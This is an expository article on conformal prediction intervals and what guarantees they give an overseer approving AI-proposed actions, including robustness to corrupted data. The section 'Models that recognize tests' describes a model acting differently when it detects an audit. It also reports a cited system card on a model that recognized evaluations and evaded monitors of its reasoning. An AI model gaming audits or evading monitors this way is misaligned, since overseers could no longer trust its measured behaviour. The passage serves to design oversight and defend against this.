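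Calibrating each hazard separately made the intervals 11% wider on that scale and removed most of the shortfall. Golkar and colleagues call this a diagnostic because they assigned hazard classes from storm reports written after the event. But a real-time version looks feasible for hurricanes, since a utility usually knows days ahead that one is coming. Coverage also fell from 90% for the outages the model predicted would be mildest to 75% for those it predicted would be most severe, a weakness utilities could check for in advance.

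The intervals matter for deciding how many crews to request in total, but they don't affect the study's results on where to send crews, because the researchers ranked counties by their probability of an outage. In the most damaging periods, stationing crews in the top tenth of counties would have reached 35.6% of the outage burden with a forecast one day ahead, 31.6% at three days and 23.8% at five.

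### Election night

On election night, news organizations estimate the uncounted vote from counties that report early. For the 2020 US presidential election, *The Washington Post* used a model that John Cherian helped develop. The model compared finished counties' results with those from the previous election and used a quantile model to relate the changes to the counties' characteristics. It then used its errors in some of the finished counties to set the width of the intervals for the unfinished ones, as in conformalized quantile regression.

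The first counties to finish aren't a random sample. If they are small and rural, the model's errors there may be a poor guide to its errors in large cities, even after it adjusts for recorded differences. This problem appeared in the 2020 replay by Gibbs and Candès, a back-test of a different model, where the coverage of fixed-level intervals dropped at each change of time zone.

Good coverage for each county doesn't guarantee good coverage for the state total. Suppose votes remain to be counted in 50 counties, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. If the errors are independent, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 7,100 votes. If the errors in every pair of counties have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 23,200 votes, so the state's interval must be more than three times as wide as if they were independent. Some correlation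 is likely, because a swing that the model fails to predict would affect many counties in the same direction.

### Waiting for outcomes

An election forecast can be checked within days or weeks, but some forecasts take much longer. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast births per woman up to 15 years ahead. Fully testing their current forecasts live would take until 2038, so they back-tested the method from 1995, 2000 and 2006 on 144 countries and territories.

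Both the network and the statistical model behind the United Nations' projections had overall coverage close to the stated levels. But in countries that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, 19.6% of outcomes fell below the UN model's 80% intervals, nearly twice the expected 10%. In forecasts starting in 2006, both models predicted that fertility would rise in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, but it fell in all four. The test used only three starting dates and overlapping 15-year periods, so a single worldwide trend could make either model look much better or worse calibrated than it is.

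A daily weather forecast can be checked against more than 1,000 outcomes in three years, but a utility may see only a few hurricanes in that time. Most records of forecasting systems in use contain very few crises, so they provide little evidence of how well the intervals perform in one, even when outcomes arrive quickly.

The CDC calculated the coverage of its case forecasts while they were still in use, and stopped posting them when coverage kept falling. Outside researchers could later check the same forecasts in the public archive. A private utility or hospital could also keep its intervals and outcomes, but outsiders could check its coverage only if it published both.

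Live records include difficulties that benchmarks usually leave out, such as late reports, corrected data and people's reactions to the forecasts. If a forecast of a surge persuades people to stay home, the reported cases reflect that response. A back-test of a new model can't include responses to its forecasts, because nobody saw them at the time.

With benchmarks, researchers can test a new model immediately, give every model the same questions and change one condition at a time. A live record often can't show why a forecaster did well, because forecasters revise their methods as they go. The LNQ-ens1 team, for example, chose the weights for its three machine-learning models by hand each week, so its good coverage may be due as much to the team's judgment as to the models.

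## Which guarantees an overseer could rely on

Suppose an AI system proposes changes to a company's software and gives a 90% interval for the harm each change would do, in dollars. An overseer approves a change when the upper end of its interval is below $10,000. Even if 90% of all the intervals contain the true harm, the rate can be much lower among the approved changes.

### How approval concentrates the misses

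Suppose an overseer approves a change only when the upper end of the AI's interval for the harm is below a set limit. Of 1,000 intervals with 90% coverage, 100 miss the true harm. If 200 of the 1,000 have upper ends below the limit, and 60 of the 100 misses are among those 200, coverage is 140/200 = 70% for the approved changes and 760/800 = 95% for the refused ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the intervals for approved changes miss three times as often as claimed.

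Approval favors underestimates of harm, just as choosing the proteins with the highest predicted brightness favored overestimates. A change whose true harm is above the limit can be approved only if its interval misses the true value. Some of the 60 misses may not matter, since the true harm could be below the interval, or above it but still under the limit.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found a more extreme case in a search for drugs against HIV. Only 3% of the molecules in their data were active. Each conformal set contained either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive," and they picked the molecules whose set was "active" alone. At a 90% level, overall coverage was almost exactly 90%, but about 80% of the picks were inactive. A set with both answers always contains the truth, so all the misses, about 10% of the molecules, were among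 the picks, which made up only about an eighth of the molecules. At a 99% level, more than 35% of the picks were still inactive.

Raising the confidence level helps, as it did for subgroups of patients. At 98%, at most 20 of the 200 approved intervals would miss the truth. But 98% intervals are wider, so fewer upper ends fall below the limit. If only 100 changes qualify, all 20 misses could be among them, which would lower their coverage to 80%, and the overseer would have to raise the level again.

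### Guarantees for the approved cases

Jin and Candès propose a rule that finds a level to match the number of approvals. Applied to the overseer's problem, it starts with the gap between the limit and the predicted harm. For each proposed change, it computes

p = (1 + number of calibration cases that the model underestimated by at least this gap) ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases. If the predicted harm is 4, the gap is 6. If the model underestimated 9 of 999 calibration cases by 6 or more, p is 10/1,000, or 1%. A small p means that the model would have to be unusually wrong for the harm to reach the limit.

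The overseer then sorts the m proposed changes by p and approves the k changes with the smallest p, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p is at most q × k/m, and q is the share of approvals that the overseer will tolerate being wrong. With 1,000 proposals and a q of 10%, the overseer can approve 200 if the 200th smallest p is at most 2%, which corresponds to the 98% level above. If the calibration cases and the proposals are exchangeable, at most 10% of the approved changes will reach the limit, on average.

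That average is over many batches of proposals. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that existing methods mainly control this average rather than the share of errors in a given batch. A rule that made no wrong approvals in nine batches and only wrong ones in the tenth would have an average error share of 10%.

An overseer may also want a reliable interval for each approved change, to estimate the total harm or plan for repairs. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) provides one by recalibrating after the selection. The method sets the new interval's width using only the calibration cases that the same rule would have selected in the new case's place. In the example, about 30% of the original intervals for such cases would miss, so the method would widen the approved intervals until only 10% did. The proof holds for any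 selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases, including a rule based on where each interval ends.

The new interval may extend above the limit of 10. If the overseer then withdraws approval from the changes for which it does, the guarantee no longer applies to the remaining changes, because they have been selected a second time. The method is therefore better for estimating the harm from approved changes than for deciding which ones to approve. It also needs more data, because it uses only the calibration cases that pass the check. If a fifth of them pass, 1,000 cases leave about 200.

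When Jin and Ren tested ordinary conformal sets on the HIV data, coverage was too low for the molecules with the lowest predicted activity and higher than necessary for those with the highest. A different nonconformity score reversed the pattern. An overseer therefore can't tell in advance whether selection will lower coverage, or by how much. The recalibrated sets reached the nominal coverage level in both cases.

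### A guarantee for each action

Wrong refusals can do harm too, for example if the system has proposed a fix for a security flaw. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, guarantee coverage separately for the cases that receive each action. Their decision rule chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the outcomes in the prediction set. The overseer's rule is a simple example. If refusing a change always means a loss of 10, approving it has the better worst case exactly when the upper end of the interval is below 10.

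Separate calibration for approved and refused changes doesn't work directly, because widening the intervals moves some changes from one group to the other. The researchers instead give each action its own threshold and fit all the thresholds together, using the same asymmetric penalty as a quantile model. They repeat the fit for every possible outcome of the new case. Under exchangeability, coverage for each action is then at least the nominal level. For independent cases without ties, it exceeds that level by at most

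number of actions ÷ [(n + 1) × share of cases that receive the action]

With two actions, 1,000 calibration cases and a 20% approval rate, the excess for approved changes is at most about 1 percentage point. Intervals for actions the system rarely takes may be much wider than necessary.

In a test on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and a 95% level, this was the only method that reached the required coverage for every action. It recommended quarantine for 2.7% of the images, while the other methods never did. It also made fewer choices with highly adverse results, in this test and in one on film recommendations.

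Zhu and colleagues stress that the stronger guarantee enlarged the sets only slightly, from an average of 3.25 diagnoses to 3.37. But there were only four possible diagnoses, so both kinds of set ruled out less than one on average, and a doctor would learn little from most of them. The guarantee also requires a finite list of actions, and the theorem assumes that the thresholds minimize the penalty exactly, but the software searches for them step by step.

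### Limiting the expected loss

Coverage counts a miss of $1,000 the same as a miss of $1 million. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the expected loss instead. The developer needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, and a loss that never rises as λ increases and never exceeds a known ceiling B. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

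(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss that calibration case i would have caused at that setting, and α is now the largest acceptable average loss.

In the software example, λ could be a safety margin, so that the overseer approves a change only if its predicted harm plus λ is below 10. The loss is the actual harm for an approved change and zero for a refused one. Suppose an automatic shutdown caps the harm at 100, there are 999 calibration cases, and the overseer accepts an average loss of 0.5 per proposal. The total loss across the calibration cases plus 100 must then be at most 500, so the overseer picks the smallest margin at which the calibration changes they would have approved did at most 400 of harm in total.

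The rule uses the ceiling B because the loss of the new case is unknown. If the overseer knew that loss, the rule could use it instead of B, and the margin would be the same or smaller. At that margin, the average loss over all 1,000 cases is at most 0.5, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most 0.5. Using the margin computed with B cannot increase it. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the rule is ordinary conformal prediction.

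The researchers tested the rule on a model that marks growths in images of the gut. They used 1,000 calibration images and set a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the model may miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.9% of each growth.

The number of cases needed grows with the ceiling B, which is a serious obstacle when the worst case is a catastrophe. Even if no calibration case causes any loss, B ÷ (n + 1) must be at most α, which takes 199 cases in the software example. If the worst possible harm were $1 billion and the acceptable average were $1,000, the overseer would need about a million cases. If nothing caps the harm, the rule gives no guarantee.

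The rule can also fail badly if more caution sometimes increases the loss, as when refusing a change leaves a security flaw open. The researchers prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the ceiling. To remedy this, they replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is useful only if the loss almost never rises with caution. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to other losses, provided the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result.

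If an overseer approves a fifth of the proposals, an average loss of 0.5 per proposal can mean an average loss of 2.5 per approval. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a guarantee for either average. They recommend controlling the average per proposal when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and the average per approval when only low-risk cases should go ahead.

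To control the total loss, they scale losses to between 0 and 1 and use the calibration data to give each proposal a non-negative number E, chosen so that the average of loss × E is at most 1. The overseer approves a proposal if E is at least 1/α. The loss from an approved proposal is then at most α × loss × E, so the expected loss per proposal is at most α. To control the average loss per approval, they compare the values of E across a batch. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also aims to control the risk among accepted cases, using a method that selects the cases first.

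### Asking a person

A system can also ask a person when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, a language model lists possible next steps and adds "an option not listed here." The model gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on each task's least probable correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

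In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food in 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of them, compared with 38% when it never asked a person for help, but it asked in 92% of the trials. The guarantee applies to the robot and the person together. It would have allowed the robot to fail every trial it handled alone, because these were only 8% of the total. The guarantee also assumes that the robot perceives objects correctly, can carry out the chosen step, and gets accurate answers from the person.

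*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to debates between three language models. It averaged the models' stated probabilities for each answer to an exam question and built conformal sets at a 95% level. In 586 cases, all three models finally agreed on a wrong answer. In 81.9% of these cases, the set didn't contain exactly one answer, so a person would have reviewed them. In the other 106 or so, the system would have acted on the wrong answer. Simple cutoffs on the highest probability caught about as many errors. The conformal version adds a guarantee, at the 95% level, that the set contains the right answer if the round of debate is fixed in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of single-answer sets, or a system that stops the debate as soon as such a set appears.

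*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, proposes a method meant to limit wrong actions directly. The method finds the most similar debates in the calibration data and computes how often they led to a correct answer. It then subtracts one allowance for differences between those debates and the new one, and another for chance. The system acts only if the result is above a threshold set from a declared budget for wrong actions.

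With the researchers' settings, the allowance for chance is 7.6 percentage points even with 512 similar debates, the largest number they use. The method therefore can't certify an accuracy above about 92%. They also reserve 5 points of the budget for other failures, so the smallest usable budget is about 12.6% of all cases, which is far too high for dangerous actions. On the datasets where the system acted often, wrong actions used only 9% to 12% of the budget. This is expected, because the researchers chose the budgets to keep usage at or below 10% on part of the training data.

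An overseer who lets a model decide when to ask a person will get very different behavior from different models, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found in *Act or Escalate?*. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a person, a system should act only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. The researchers told eight language models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded whether each model acted on it. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. Without this information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition tested.

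Training can correct a model's decision rule, but someone still has to measure the model's accuracy. After training on worked examples, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made almost no wrong decisions when the prompt gave its accuracy. Without that figure, its answers relied on a made-up one, and only about 84% of its decisions were correct.

### How people use prediction sets

Asking a person to choose from the set helps only if the person chooses well. Suppose the set contains the right option in 95% of cases, but has more than one option in two-thirds of all cases, so a person has to choose. If the person chooses wrongly one time in ten, the success rate falls from 95% to about 88%.

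In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Jessica Hullman's lab tested how people use such lists. People labeled images with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten answers, or with a 95% conformal set. On images like those in the model's training data, the sets offered little advantage over the other displays and lowered accuracy for some kinds of image. On altered images, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, even though the sets averaged 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones.

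On the altered images, the sets contained the correct label 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the top ten answers and 70% for the top answer. The sets may therefore have helped simply because they included the correct label more often, whether or not people understood the guarantee.

A set is hard to use partly because it doesn't indicate which of its options are most likely. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, show that the best way to use a set is well defined for someone who wants the best worst-case result, but not for someone who wants the best average result. In the image experiment, some people formed their own judgment and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set.

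People can also wrongly take the stated level as the chance that a particular set contains the truth. Suppose a doctor initially gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees a 95% set containing only B and C. A doctor who makes this mistake would now give A a 5% chance. But A was the most likely disease to begin with, so sets that exclude it may be wrong much more than 5% of the time. An overseer makes the same mistake by assuming that the harm from an approved change has a 90% chance of falling within its 90% interval.

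### Corrupted data and manipulated inputs

Anyone who can alter the calibration data can make the intervals too narrow. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% level, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If someone replaces the 20 largest scores with tiny ones, the original 881st smallest score becomes the threshold, and average coverage falls to 881/1,001, or about 88%. At a 99% level, the same change lowers coverage to about 97%, which triples the miss rate.

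An overseer who suspects that up to 20 of the 1,000 scores are false can use the 921st smallest instead. Coverage is then at least 90% if the suspicion is right and about 92% if all the data are genuine. At a 99% level, this defense would need the 1,011th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the intervals become infinite. A larger calibration set doesn't help if 2% of it is still false, because the false cases would outnumber the 1% of misses that the level allows.

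It is better to catch the corruption. An overseer who remeasures 200 of the 1,000 cases, chosen at random, has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 20 false scores. The overseer can also collect the calibration cases independently, so that the developer has no chance to alter them.

An attacker might instead alter the new case, for example by wording a dangerous change to look harmless. Robust conformal methods allow for this by enlarging the threshold. If alterations of a certain size can lower the predicted harm by at most 1.5, adding 1.5 to the upper end of every interval preserves the guarantee. This also widens the intervals for honest proposals, so the overseer will refuse more safe changes. The method requires a reliable limit on how far the prediction can move, which is hard to establish for a large neural network. It offers no protection against alterations larger than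 the assumed size. *Conformal Risk Control* extends its loss guarantee to adversarial settings.

Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that a coverage guarantee calibrated on a model working alone can fail when other models influence that model.

### Models that recognize tests

The coverage measured in an audit applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognizes half of the test questions as tests and gives careful intervals for those, with 98% coverage, and its other intervals have 82% coverage. The audit would measure 90% coverage. If the model recognized no cases in ordinary use as tests, its coverage there would be 82%, and collecting more test questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

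An overseer can no longer assume that a capable language model can't tell a test from real use. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed increased signs of recognizing evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding concerns confidence intervals, and a model that recognizes a test may still answer as it normally would. The concern doesn't apply to a simple quantile model that receives the same inputs in testing and in real use.

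The best defense is to audit the intervals the model gives in real use. The overseer records every interval and draws a random sample to check only after the model has answered. Nobody has decided which cases to check when the model answers, so it can't treat them differently. The audited cases are therefore exchangeable with the other cases from the same period. This doesn't protect against a model that changes its behavior later, for example when the stakes are higher, so the overseer has to keep sampling.

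### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Checking those intervals requires knowing the true outcomes. Labeling 400 examples for the robot study took between 1.5 and 4 hours, but the harm from a software change might not appear for months. Hullman notes that people often can't recalibrate a system as they use it, because they don't learn the true outcomes soon enough.

Missing outcomes leave coverage uncertain, as missing intervals do, and the outcomes that arrive early may be unrepresentative. A serious failure can come to light within a day, while confirming that a change did no harm may take a year. Early results would then make the system look worse than it is, or better if the worst harms develop slowly.

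The overseer usually can't observe the harm that a refused change would have done. Coverage can still be measured among approved changes, where it matters most for safety. But those outcomes are a poor basis for relaxing the limit, since they come only from changes that the model rated as safe. When the possible harm is small, the overseer can approve a random 5% of the changes that the rule would refuse and count each of those outcomes 20 times. When the possible harm is large, the overseer can use a simulation or an expert's estimate instead, but the measured coverage then applies to the simulated or estimated harm, which may differ from the real harm.

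### What an overseer can check

Every guarantee in the table requires correctly recorded outcomes, except the one for corrupted data, which tolerates a limited number of false scores. The guarantees in all but the last two rows also assume that the calibration cases and the new ones were exchangeable before any tampering. An overseer can make exchangeability plausible by drawing the calibration cases at random from recent use, but can't confirm it for cases that haven't arrived yet.

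| Guarantee | What else must hold | Can the overseer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on average over all cases | The calibration cases played no part in building the model | Yes, with access to development records or by collecting the cases independently |
| Coverage with one particular calibration set | The cases are independent and numerous enough | Yes for the number, and for independence if the overseer controls the sampling |
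| Coverage in groups named in advance | Each group has enough calibration cases | Yes |
| A limited average share of wrong approvals | The overseer approves strictly by the rule | Yes, and the outcomes of approved actions provide a further test |
| Coverage for selected cases | The selection rule ignores the order of the calibration cases, and nobody selects again afterward | Yes |
| Coverage for each action | The list of actions is finite, and the software finds the right thresholds | Yes for approvals, but rarely for refusals, whose outcomes are usually missing |
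| A limit on expected loss | The loss has a known ceiling and never rises with caution | Only if something enforces the ceiling, such as a spending cap |
| A success rate with help from a person | The person picks the right option whenever the set contains it | Yes, by testing people on cases with known answers |
| Wrong actions within a declared budget | Similar past cases are a good guide to accuracy | Partly, since diagnostics can expose a failure but can't rule one out |
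| Coverage despite corrupted calibration data | The number of false scores is below a stated limit | Partly, by measuring a random sample again |
| Coverage despite manipulated inputs | Alterations stay within a limit, and their effect on the score has a known maximum | Rarely for large neural networks |
| Coverage after the mix of cases changes | The relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and the change in the mix is known | Yes for the mix, but only new outcomes can test the relation |
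| A long-run miss rate | The outcomes keep arriving | Yes, but the guarantee doesn't cover any single case or short period |
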